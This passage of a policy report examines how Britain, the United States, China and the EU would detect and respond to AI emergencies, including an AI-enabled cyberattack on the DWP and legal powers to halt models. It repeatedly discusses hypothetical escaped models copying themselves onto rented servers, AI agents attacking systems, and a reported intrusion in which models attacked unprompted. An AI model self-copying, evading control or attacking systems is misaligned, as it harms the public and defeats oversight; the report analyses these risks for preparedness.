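A cyberattack tested these arrangements on Thursday 26 November. The target was the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, and spends more than any other department. The attackers tried to gain unauthorised access to its systems, and the DWP took its online services down as a precaution, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. People could not make or update claims online for universal credit, pensions or personal independence payments, a disability benefit (Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says*, 2026).

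The damage was limited because the department kept making payments and people could still use its phone lines and Jobcentres. Universal credit was back online after six days, but on 2 December the online services for pensions and personal independence payments were still down (AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack*, 2026). The department has found no evidence that it lost customers' data, although some of the affected systems held personal information.

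The government has been less consistent about the role of AI. Burnham first told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools. Later in the same answer, he said the government was "confirming" that AI had enabled it. In a written statement that day, Downing Street said only that the evidence "suggested" this. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed the attack was deliberate, malicious and enabled by AI.

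Martin reports that the government has named neither a suspect nor the agency that judged AI to be involved. Nor has it said whether AI helped human hackers or an AI agent carried out the attack itself. The response depends on which it was. If an agent was running on a commercial model, the developer could close the account and hand over its logs, but if people used AI only to write some of their code, investigators would learn more by looking for the people. Ministers could have avoided the confusion by agreeing on one sentence that gave the assessment, the agency that made it and how confident it was.

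In a second message two days later, Narayan advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience", according to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026). This is reasonable advice for anyone who relies on one bank, but the attack had hit a benefits system, not a bank. The advice also came from the AI minister rather than the Treasury or the Bank of England.

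Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause of the attack. He also asked the Department for Work and Pensions for an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments, and asked the cabinet secretary for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. The National Cyber Security Centre and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre were already investigating, and Martin finds it unclear how the investigation Burnham ordered differs from what normally happens after such an incident.

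The reviews may find new weaknesses, but the government already knew that its defences were poor. When it launched a cyber plan for its own departments in January 2026, it admitted that years of policy had failed. It also gave up on its target of protecting every government organisation from known vulnerabilities by 2030.

### What the cyber centre has counted

Burnham told MPs that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That would make November's number more than six times the monthly average for that period. It is hard to judge what this means without the totals, because the increase could be from 2 reports a month to 13 or from 200 to 1,201.

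The NCSC's warnings became more urgent during November. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. AI was finding software flaws so quickly that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

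According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers connect software designed for testing an organisation's defences to a cheap open model, or to a commercial model through an illegal reseller. AI agents then search for weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost than people could, though none of the weaknesses they have exploited is new.

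This is fairly good news for defenders, because ordinary measures such as installing software updates promptly still work. It also shows the limits of relying on cooperation with the leading AI companies, because no developer can switch off an open model running on a criminal's own computer. Against such attacks, the NCSC's advice to a hospital may do more good than the institute's access to OpenAI's next model.

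### The cyber bill and the new money

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the NCSC earlier and more complete information about cyber incidents. Under the version that ministers introduced in November 2025, organisations covered by the rules would have to report an incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Both reports would go to the NCSC and the sector's regulator. The rules already cover services such as health, energy and water, and the bill would extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It would also toughen fines.

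The bill's reporting duty would not have covered the attack on the DWP, however, because the bill excludes government services. After the attack, ministers promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to review whether the new rules should cover those services (Prime Minister's Office). Ministers can already order departments to report attacks, but a legal duty would also give an outside regulator the power to check that they do.

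The bill is also a poor substitute for a law on AI incidents, because it places duties on organisations that suffer attacks rather than on developers whose models carry them out. If the Hugging Face intrusion had hit a British data centre, the data centre might have had to report it within a day, but OpenAI would probably have had no duty under the bill to disclose that its model was responsible.

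The 2026 Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. Downing Street did not say how much of this would go to the institute. A tenth of the £700 million would be slightly more than a year of the institute's funding at its 2025 level.

Ministers plan to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, after repeated delays. Unlike the January plan for government departments, it is meant to protect businesses and the public from criminals and hostile states.

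### Ten gaps and an AI bill

Byrne's committee began its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally heard from the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The committee published its report five weeks later.

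The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The table compares them with what Downing Street offered on 30 November, when Burnham set out four principles for an international agreement.

| Gap identified by the committee | What Downing Street offered |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | The institute will publish international standards for discussion |
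| No legal power to obtain models | A request for transparency, and an offer of independent evaluation |
| No independent check on companies' safety claims | A principle that independent experts can check developers |
| Weak controls on training and on models used inside a company | No specific measure |
| No duty to show that a model is safe before release | No specific measure |
| No mandatory reporting of AI incidents | A principle that developers report quickly |
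| No power to restrict or halt a model | A principle that people can step in when AI goes wrong |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | A principle that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors |
| Weak liability and redress | No specific measure |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No specific measure |

Burnham's principles address only four of the ten gaps, and only as aims for an agreement between countries, not as British law. The committee wants ministers to act at home too. It suggests Britain may need five approaches at once: laws against known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention.

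The duty to prevent harm is the most ambitious of the domestic proposals. It could work like health and safety law, under which an employer must protect workers even from hazards that no statute lists. Such a duty would suit a technology that changes faster than Parliament can legislate. However, developers would not know exactly what the law required of them until a regulator or court had decided some cases.

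The government conventionally has two months to respond to a committee's report, so its formal response is due in January 2027. Burnham responded informally to the Liaison Committee, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne welcomed the four principles as similar to his committee's own, then asked whether the companies would accept them, since Anthropic had recently redacted an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there were worried enough to want intervention. He also suggested embedding independent experts in the laboratories. But a company that wants rules in general can still refuse to hand over a particular document, and the government has no power to compel it to do so.

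Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but no such law has followed. In a Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, the minister spoke mainly about investment and new "AI growth zones" (Parallel Parliament's *AI safety*, 2025). The tone had changed by October 2026, when Narayan, the AI minister, promised greater safeguards and described frontier AI as "a question of national security". Woollacott (2026), in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, asks whether the pledges go far enough. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for new AI legislation in September. Downing Street's announcement of 30 November set out principles for an international agreement but did not promise a dedicated AI bill.

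Britain has a reasonable case for seeking an international agreement before passing a domestic law. Most leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. If Britain acted alone, a company might release its models there later or not at all, and British businesses and hospitals would lose access to them. British rules written now might also conflict with what other countries agree a year later.

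The case against waiting is that the G20 summit in Manchester is not until November 2027 and may not produce an agreement. Britain could also set conditions for companies that sell AI in its own market, as the European Union does. Some of the powers it lacks have little to do with foreign companies' products. Ministers don't need an international agreement to protect British whistleblowers, or to require data centres in Britain by law to shut down an escaped model. A short bill could cover these measures first and leave the standards for new models to the international talks.

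## How are the United States, China and the European Union organised?

Most of the companies that build frontier models are American or Chinese, so the US or Chinese government would make the first decisions in many AI crises. The European Union has few leading developers, but it has more legal power over frontier models than Britain does. The three divide the work of testing, warning and deciding differently, and a foreign official who needed help quickly would have to know whom to call and what that person could do.

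### Who tests American models

The American counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute is a small centre in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name is consistent with an order of 29 September 2026 replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The White House announced the order in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

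In April the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the centre's parent body, NIST, has been acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why.

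Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had also asked the centre's staff to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics worry that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money. In an emergency, the connection might well save time, because the model's testers would be closer to the person deciding how to respond. It is less welcome the rest of the time, when hospitals, banks and allied governments need test results they can read and trust.

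Congress could make the centre more permanent. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A committee vote is only an early step. While the centre exists by executive decision, the executive branch can quickly change its name, director or purpose.

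The second tester is the NSA, and it now has the more important job. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, told the NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to set up a secret test of models' hacking ability. The process works like this:

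1. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets a threshold of hacking ability. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development has reached the threshold.
3. If it has, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to anyone else outside the company.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

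A developer may decline at any step. The order states that this part does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit for new models. An official has since said the administration has finalised the framework, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The threshold measures only hacking ability, so a model might fall below it even if it could help someone design a pathogen or was very good at AI research, the ability that most worried the directors of Britain's institute in November.

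The secrecy of the threshold is another problem. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model has met it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they have contracts with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would therefore probably be better at finding technical errors than at contradicting their sponsor.

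Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. A rural hospital currently cannot tell whether it qualifies for early access to a model that could find security flaws in its network before criminals do. Publishing these criteria would reveal little sensitive information. The case for keeping the threshold itself secret is stronger, because an adversary could learn from it what the NSA finds hard to defend against.

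### Warnings and decisions in Washington

American developers' legal duties to report AI incidents come from states such as California and New York, not from the federal government. The White House opposes differing state rules. Its *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists among the president's achievements a December 2025 order to protect AI companies from the cost of complying with them. Companies have a fair complaint when two states ask for the same facts in different forms. But if the administration got rid of the state laws without replacing them, the federal government would depend entirely on what companies chose to tell it.

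Executive Order 14409 created one new place to send warnings. It directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure, which join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them, and decides which to repair first. This is useful because models now find flaws faster than people can fix them, and it could have prevented some of the hurried patching behind the NSA's outage in November. But the clearinghouse handles software flaws, not models that misbehave, so a developer whose model had copied itself onto rented servers would have no obvious reason to report this to the Treasury.

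A presidential memo in June told the national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). Executive Order 14409 also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into a computer. That deters criminals, but it is poorly suited to cases like the Hugging Face intrusion, in which no person had told the models to attack.

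On 4 October Trump named a group to coordinate all this. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the "Super Intelligence Force", whose other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (ABC News, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), which makes the report due around 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

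Having an intelligence chief in charge helps because Clayton can draw on secret information about foreign laboratories, which a commerce official would struggle to get, and he has direct access to the president. But the group looks more like a policy review than a crisis team. Its announced tasks are to keep America ahead in AI, protect Americans' interests and consult everyone from religious organisations to AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported on the planned group a day before the announcement, and Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) gave its purpose in the headline. None of these accounts mentions a power to give companies orders.

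For now, the administration relies on the companies' own promises. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology leaders signed a separate accord on the same day as the order. Trump had asked them for "tremendous self-policing". According to ABC News, his administration has not said how it will check whether they keep the accord.

### What the Action Plan promised

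The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mainly about building AI faster, but a short part deals with incidents. Under the plan, NIST and the centre now called CAISI would help ensure that the standards and equipment of incident-response teams take account of AI. CISA would revise its playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that federal agencies follow after a cyberattack, so that security officers also consult people who understand AI. The Department of Homeland Security would lead a new centre through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure would share information about threats to AI security.

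Four months later, Egan, Michaels and Withers assessed the plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They called it a solid blueprint but found that many of its measures lacked legal authority, detailed rules or money. They think the government needs to be able to notice new risks, change policy quickly and contain an incident.

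One argument for preparing for AI emergencies is aimed at a US administration that dislikes regulation. On this view, AI moves faster than lawmaking, so an early rule will rest on projections and may be bad. But safeguards take time to build, so a government that waits for proof may have nothing ready. Proponents add that preparation protects American leadership in AI, because a disaster could set the industry back for decades, as the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did for nuclear power. The nuclear comparison supports preparation more clearly than any particular rule, since people still disagree about whether the accidents or the regulation that followed did more to stop new reactors.

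Egan and colleagues made nine recommendations, some of them with several parts. The events of 2026 answered a few and went against others.

| What Egan and colleagues recommended in November 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly | It has $10 million a year and no permanent head, and the NSA decides which models are "covered" |
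| Plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, in case voluntary arrangements fail | Access to models is still voluntary |
| Set up a working group on AI and national security under the National Security Council and the White House science office | The Super Intelligence Force may do part of this, under the director of national intelligence |
| Prepare contingency plans for AI risk scenarios | No public plan |
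| Report regularly to Congress on new risks | The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff |
| Bring AI companies into playbooks, information sharing and joint exercises | The Treasury's clearinghouse includes them, but only for software flaws |
| Review incidents afterwards and learn from them | The nearest model, the Cyber Safety Review Board, lost its members in January 2025 |

The other two recommendations are to harmonise policy with allies and to discuss with foreign governments, including adversaries, how best to respond to AI incidents.

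The administration could reply that voluntary cooperation has worked in an important case. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses they had found, although no federal licence depended on it, and the NSA was able to act before anyone published the details. But both companies wanted to cooperate, and Egan and colleagues expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness.

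### Is there a federal plan for an AI emergency?

The US federal government does not appear to have a public plan for what to do if a model shows a dangerous ability or escapes its developer's control. Executive Order 14409 sets out how a developer can have a model tested, but not what anyone must do if the test reveals a danger. A classified plan may exist, but the cloud companies and state governors who would have to carry out parts of it may not know what they would need to do.

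US officials would probably start from the arrangements for cyberattacks. A 2016 national plan made the FBI responsible for pursuing the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security for helping victims, and the intelligence director's office for gathering intelligence. These roles suit an attack on a hospital chain, even one that an AI agent carries out. They suit an escaped model less well, because there may be no attacker to pursue and no victim yet to help, and none of the three roles covers dealing with the developer.

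If an American developer discovered copies of an unreleased model running on rented servers, the FBI could investigate, CISA could warn the owners of networks, and the director of national intelligence could ask whether a foreign state was involved. The NSA might have tested the model's hacking ability, CAISSI's staff might know how else it behaves, and the Treasury's clearinghouse could distribute fixes for any software flaws the model had used. But the developer has no published instructions on which of the six to call first, and none of them has a publicly assigned duty to have the servers switched off.

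### China's testing and chain of command

China regulates AI services much more tightly than the United States does. Since August 2023 a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices the internet. It can have a product taken off the market, and in a 2025 campaign it acted against more than 3,500 AI products.

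These assessments concentrate on problems in a model's output, such as politically forbidden content, discrimination and leaks of personal data. A model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could therefore pass. The rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public, so they might not cover a laboratory's strongest unreleased system.

Chinese officials have become more interested in more severe dangers. A governance framework issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons. State-backed researchers also test for some of these dangers. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which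 a model must not cross. This framework is a proposal that companies may adopt voluntarily.

Warnings go up through the regulators and the police. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within an hour, far sooner than the American and European laws on frontier models require. The Communist Party's leadership makes the most important decisions. Xi Jinping chairs both the party commission that oversees the CAC and the one that oversees national security, so a warning about AI could in principle reach the top without passing between rival ministries. It is harder to judge from outside whether it would get there quickly. Local officials and companies may hesitate to report bad news, as officials in Wuhan did in the first weeks of COVID-19.

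### China's emergency plan

In February 2025, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the National Emergency Response Plan, which covers AI security incidents. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top policymaking body, that China should build systems to monitor AI, give early warning of its risks and respond to emergencies.

The plan is general and leaves the detail to others. Its subject is also broad, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An "AI *anquan* incident" could be a model that escapes its developer, a leak of user data or a chatbot that spreads forbidden political content.

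More detail came in September 2025, when TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published an emergency guide for generative AI services. The guide sorts incidents by the four grades that China uses for many other emergencies: especially major, major, relatively serious and ordinary. It also divides a company's work into four stages, and a company that runs a popular chatbot might apply them as follows:

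1. **Preparation:** it appoints a response team, writes a plan and holds drills.
2. **Monitoring and warning:** it watches for signs of trouble, such as a sudden run of prohibited answers, and judges how serious they are.
3. **Response:** it contains the problem, for example by blocking a feature or suspending the service, and informs the authorities.
4. **Review:** it finds the cause, repairs the weakness and changes its plan.

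The guide is advisory. It also assumes the service is already running, so it would help least with a model that escaped before release. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* finds a similar weakness in the wider Chinese system, whose four phases are prevention, warning, response and recovery. The first two still lack concrete mechanisms for advanced AI. The paper proposes filling this gap with if-then commitments like those Western developers have adopted.

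Chinese companies' own promises have been more general. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up teams to manage risk, have testers attack their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models' limits, and support research on the dangers of advanced AI. The commitments contain no threshold at which a company must stop developing or releasing a model, so a foreign government can't tell from them when a Chinese laboratory would warn others of a danger.

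Many leading Chinese models also have open weights. The CAC can order a company to take down its app or delete its download page, but it cannot recall copies that people abroad already have. Regulators can therefore act effectively on these models only before release, the stage at which China's emergency arrangements are least developed.

Abroad, China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association as its counterpart to the AI security institutes. The association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its main purpose so far has been to represent China in international discussions of AI safety. Its members include respected scientists with access to senior officials. A foreign institute could usefully compare test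 methods with them, but in a crisis they could not make promises on the government's behalf or order a Chinese company to hand over its logs.

### The European Union's powers over models

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the AI Act's computing threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a powerful model while it is still in training, if the developer plans to sell it in Europe.

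Developers do most of the testing themselves, and the law requires them to look for systemic risks and reduce those they find. Companies that follow the EU's code of practice also report each model's risks to the AI Office by the time they release the model. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, so it must show in some other way that it obeys the law.

The AI Office doesn't have to accept what a developer reports. The AI Act lets the Commission take four steps that neither Britain's institute nor CAISSI can compel:

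- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code;
- require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk;
- restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert" about a particular model. This gives European researchers a direct way to warn government, which American researchers lack.

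Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and not its powers over frontier models. The Commission has had those powers for only four months, which is too short to tell how readily officials will use them. Ordering a leading company to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses rely on would be a hard decision, and the company might challenge it in court.

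The Commission's decision may also be slow. The Act provides for a dialogue with the developer before the Commission requires anything, and the developer may offer commitments during that dialogue. This is fair when officials and a company disagree about a test result, but it is little use when copies of a model are spreading from one cloud company to another. A withdrawal order also applies to the developer and the market, so it would not by itself shut down copies that nobody was selling. A model that a company uses only for internal work, without affecting outsiders, may not count as being on the European market.

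### Where the EU's powers stop

The EU treaties and the AI Act both leave national security to each member state. The Act does not apply to AI that a government or company uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The French defence ministry could buy a model for planning military operations, and the AI Office would have no say in that use.

The limit also matters for ordinary commercial models. If the AI Office evaluated one and found that it could break into power stations' control systems, the Commission could require the developer to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but it could not send an intelligence service to find out whether Russia already had a copy, or tell the Polish army to prepare for a blackout. Those decisions belong to 27 national governments, whose agencies differ greatly in size and AI expertise. France set up a national institute in January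 2025 to bring its AI evaluators together under the prime minister's defence and security staff. Smaller states may have only a few people able to understand its findings.

Governments can coordinate through the EU's general crisis arrangements. The EU-CyCLONe network links the national authorities that manage large cyberattacks, and a blueprint updated in June 2025 sets out who does what in a cyber crisis. In the most serious emergencies, the country holding the EU's rotating presidency can bring governments and EU institutions together to agree a common political response. These arrangements would suit an AI agent that attacked hospitals in several countries fairly well, but they might not cover an escaped model that had not yet attacked anyone. The EU also has no specific plan for when the AI Office should pass its concerns from product supervisors to crisis managers.

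The gap also exists within the member states, as the lack of agreed thresholds in Shamir and colleagues' exercises showed. The AI Office could give them common definitions and share its knowledge of the model, but it couldn't make the decision for them.

### The three compared

| | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | CAISSI and the NSA, with developers' consent | Companies, under assessments required by the CAC; state-backed laboratories | Developers, with the AI Office able to run its own evaluations |
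| Who receives warnings | State offices by law; federal agencies if companies choose to tell them | The CAC, the police and sector regulators | The AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate |
| Who decides | The president; no public lead agency for an escaped model | The party leadership | The Commission on a model's place in the market; member states on security |
| Emergency plan | General cyber plan; no public plan for AI | National plan that names AI, and an advisory guide for AI services | General crisis arrangements; no specific plan for AI |
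| What is missing | A legal right to test models, and a named lead | Public thresholds, and detailed measures for prevention and warning | Fast emergency powers, and a link between the AI Office and national security agencies |

The location of AI computing power would matter a great deal in a crisis that crossed borders. According to Egan and colleagues, the United States houses 74.4% of the world's computing power for AI, and private companies own almost 94% of that, so about 70% of the world total is in American private hands. An escaped model would therefore probably end up on servers that American law can reach. Europe's power to withdraw a product would have little effect on those servers, so European governments would be asking for help from the US federal government, which has not said publicly which agency would provide it.

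Foreign officials might also reach people who understand the problem but cannot act on it. The AI Office can explain a model's weaknesses but does not command any country's cyber forces. The scientists in China's association can discuss loss of control in detail but can't bind the party leadership. CAISI's staff may have tested the model that escaped, but they would need another agency to respond. A government with only these contacts would still have to find officials with the authority to act.

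Finally, the three could disagree about whether there was a crisis, because they measure danger differently, and one could start an emergency response before the other two had begun to investigate. Suppose a model copies itself to servers in Virginia, Frankfurt and Shanghai, and does nothing else for two days. Under the EU's code of practice, the developer would have five days to report it. In the United States, the model might exceed the NSA's secret threshold, which is based on a model's abilities, but that would create no public duty to act. Chinese officials would grade the incident mainly by the damage done, so they might put it near the bottom of their scale.

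## Who should decide in an AI emergency, and with what powers?

An elected leader should take the most serious decisions in an AI emergency, such as switching off a service that hospitals use or accusing another state, because voters and parliament can hold the leader to account. Who should advise the leader and carry out the decision is harder to settle. A government could add AI to its existing crisis machinery, create a dedicated emergency centre, give its AI security institute a formal crisis role, or bring frontier development under its own control. Under any of these designs, officials need legal powers over AI companies and computing. In Britain and the United States, many of those powers are missing or untested.

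### Using the crisis machinery that exists

Britain is mostly taking this route. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in an October written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government was planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm. The NCSC, the culture department and the AI Security Institute are working on the plans. Narayan also promised a specialist capability for major incidents but described only first steps towards it.

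The case for this design is that ministers already know how COBR works and officials can assemble it at short notice. Much of the work would be familiar from other emergencies. Wilkinson and colleagues studied past crises and found that the governance that followed worked best when it built on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring.

However, general crisis staff may not recognise an AI emergency until it has done visible damage. In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, the first signs are test results inside a company, and the few employees who are worried don't know whom to contact. COBR cannot meet to discuss the danger until someone reports it. Defenders of the existing system can reply that a duty officer trained in AI, with a phone number that every developer has, would fix this cheaply. They are right as long as someone is responsible for keeping the number staffed.

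### A dedicated emergency centre

Wasil and colleagues propose a permanent unit that would forecast dangerous AI abilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. Its main advantage would be speed, because people would know where to send a warning. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a precedent in CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence that the United States set up in 1959. In its first year, the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one.

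A unit that waits for rare events is easy to cut, though. After the Ebola epidemic of 2014–16, the White House had a directorate for global health security, but it disbanded it in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19, and moved some of the staff to other teams. An AI centre could protect itself by doing useful work every week, such as reading reports of near misses, running drills and checking contacts at cloud companies. There is now plenty of this work. But a centre without its own testers would still have to ask the AI security institute what a model could do.

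### A formal role for the security institute

Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give AI security institutes a formal mandate and funding to respond to crises, as well as to advise and monitor. The people who have tested a model know more about it than anyone else in government. According to Narayan, the British institute was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. If that model later escaped, the institute's staff would already know something about its abilities and safeguards, and whom to call at Google.

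If the institute had a crisis role, it could lose the access that makes it useful, because companies may be warier of testers who can order a shutdown. It might also be slow to admit that it had missed a danger in a model it had tested.

The best answer to the first problem is to separate advice from orders. The institute would have to give ministers a written assessment within a few hours, including how confident it was and where its staff disagreed. Ministers would then decide what to do. British aviation has a similar division, where accident investigators look for causes without assigning blame and a separate regulator can ground aircraft. Outside evaluators could help with the second problem by checking the institute's assessment.

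The best arrangement for Britain is probably for COBR to coordinate the response, the institute to assess the model, and a small permanent desk to take the calls. This would fit within existing government structures. The United States would need to strengthen its small civilian testing centre before it could do the same.

### A government-run frontier project

The most drastic design would put the development of the most powerful AI under state control. Hastings-Woodhouse examines how the United States might do this safely, but does not recommend doing it. The government would see dangerous results directly and could stop work without needing legal authority over a private firm. It could also guard the models better, since companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing them.

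In this plan, both engineers and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. The project would need to make a positive case for safety at fixed checkpoints before continuing. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority over decisions such as training a new model. The project's geopolitics staff would prepare for the discovery of an unacceptable risk and for insiders trying to seize power.

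The government would have a conflict of interest, because it would build and police the technology while wanting to win the race. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, after critics complained that it put promotion first. Foreign rivals might also see the project as a bid for dominance and try to sabotage it.

Supporters can point to the board, a separate audit team and a protected channel for staff who disagree. These would help if Congress made it hard for a president to dismiss the board. But nobody could set up such a project during an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse also warns that a careless project could damage national security more than leaving development to companies.

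### Which powers exist in law?

Officials responding to an escaped model or a dangerous release might need five powers. The table shows how far British and American law already provides them.

| Power | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compel a developer to give information | No general power; an amendment to the cyber bill could add one | The Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for this |
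| Halt a deployment | No power designed for AI; emergency regulations might allow it | No general power; emergency economic powers might work if the threat is foreign |
| Halt a training run | As above, and only in Britain | The government might claim the computing under the Defense Production Act, but this is contested |
| Order a cloud provider to cut off computing | Emergency regulations might allow it | Emergency economic powers might cover foreign customers; unclear for American ones |
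| Enter premises | Police with a warrant, if they suspect a crime; emergency regulations could go further | Investigators with a warrant; some inspection under the Defense Production Act |

Britain's broadest emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including ban an activity or take property. Suppose a frontier model has copied itself to a data centre near London. Ministers would have to work through these steps:

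1. Show that there is an emergency, meaning an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or, through war or terrorism, national security. Damage to human welfare includes deaths, and disruption to supplies of money, food or energy, to communications or to health services.
2. Show that the emergency has happened or is about to happen, that the need for new rules is urgent, and that existing law may not be enough.
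3. Make regulations in proportion to the danger. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can do so alone if waiting would cause serious delay.
4. Put the regulations before Parliament as soon as practicable. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones.

The first two steps are easy if the model is attacking hospitals. But if it has sat idle for two days, a court might doubt that serious damage was about to happen, even though a shutdown would do the most good then. Staff who disobey the regulations face at most three months in prison, and the regulations would not apply to servers in Virginia. The government did not use these powers even during COVID-19, when it relied on public health law and a new Act of Parliament, so nobody knows how the courts would apply them to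 AI.

### American powers and their limits

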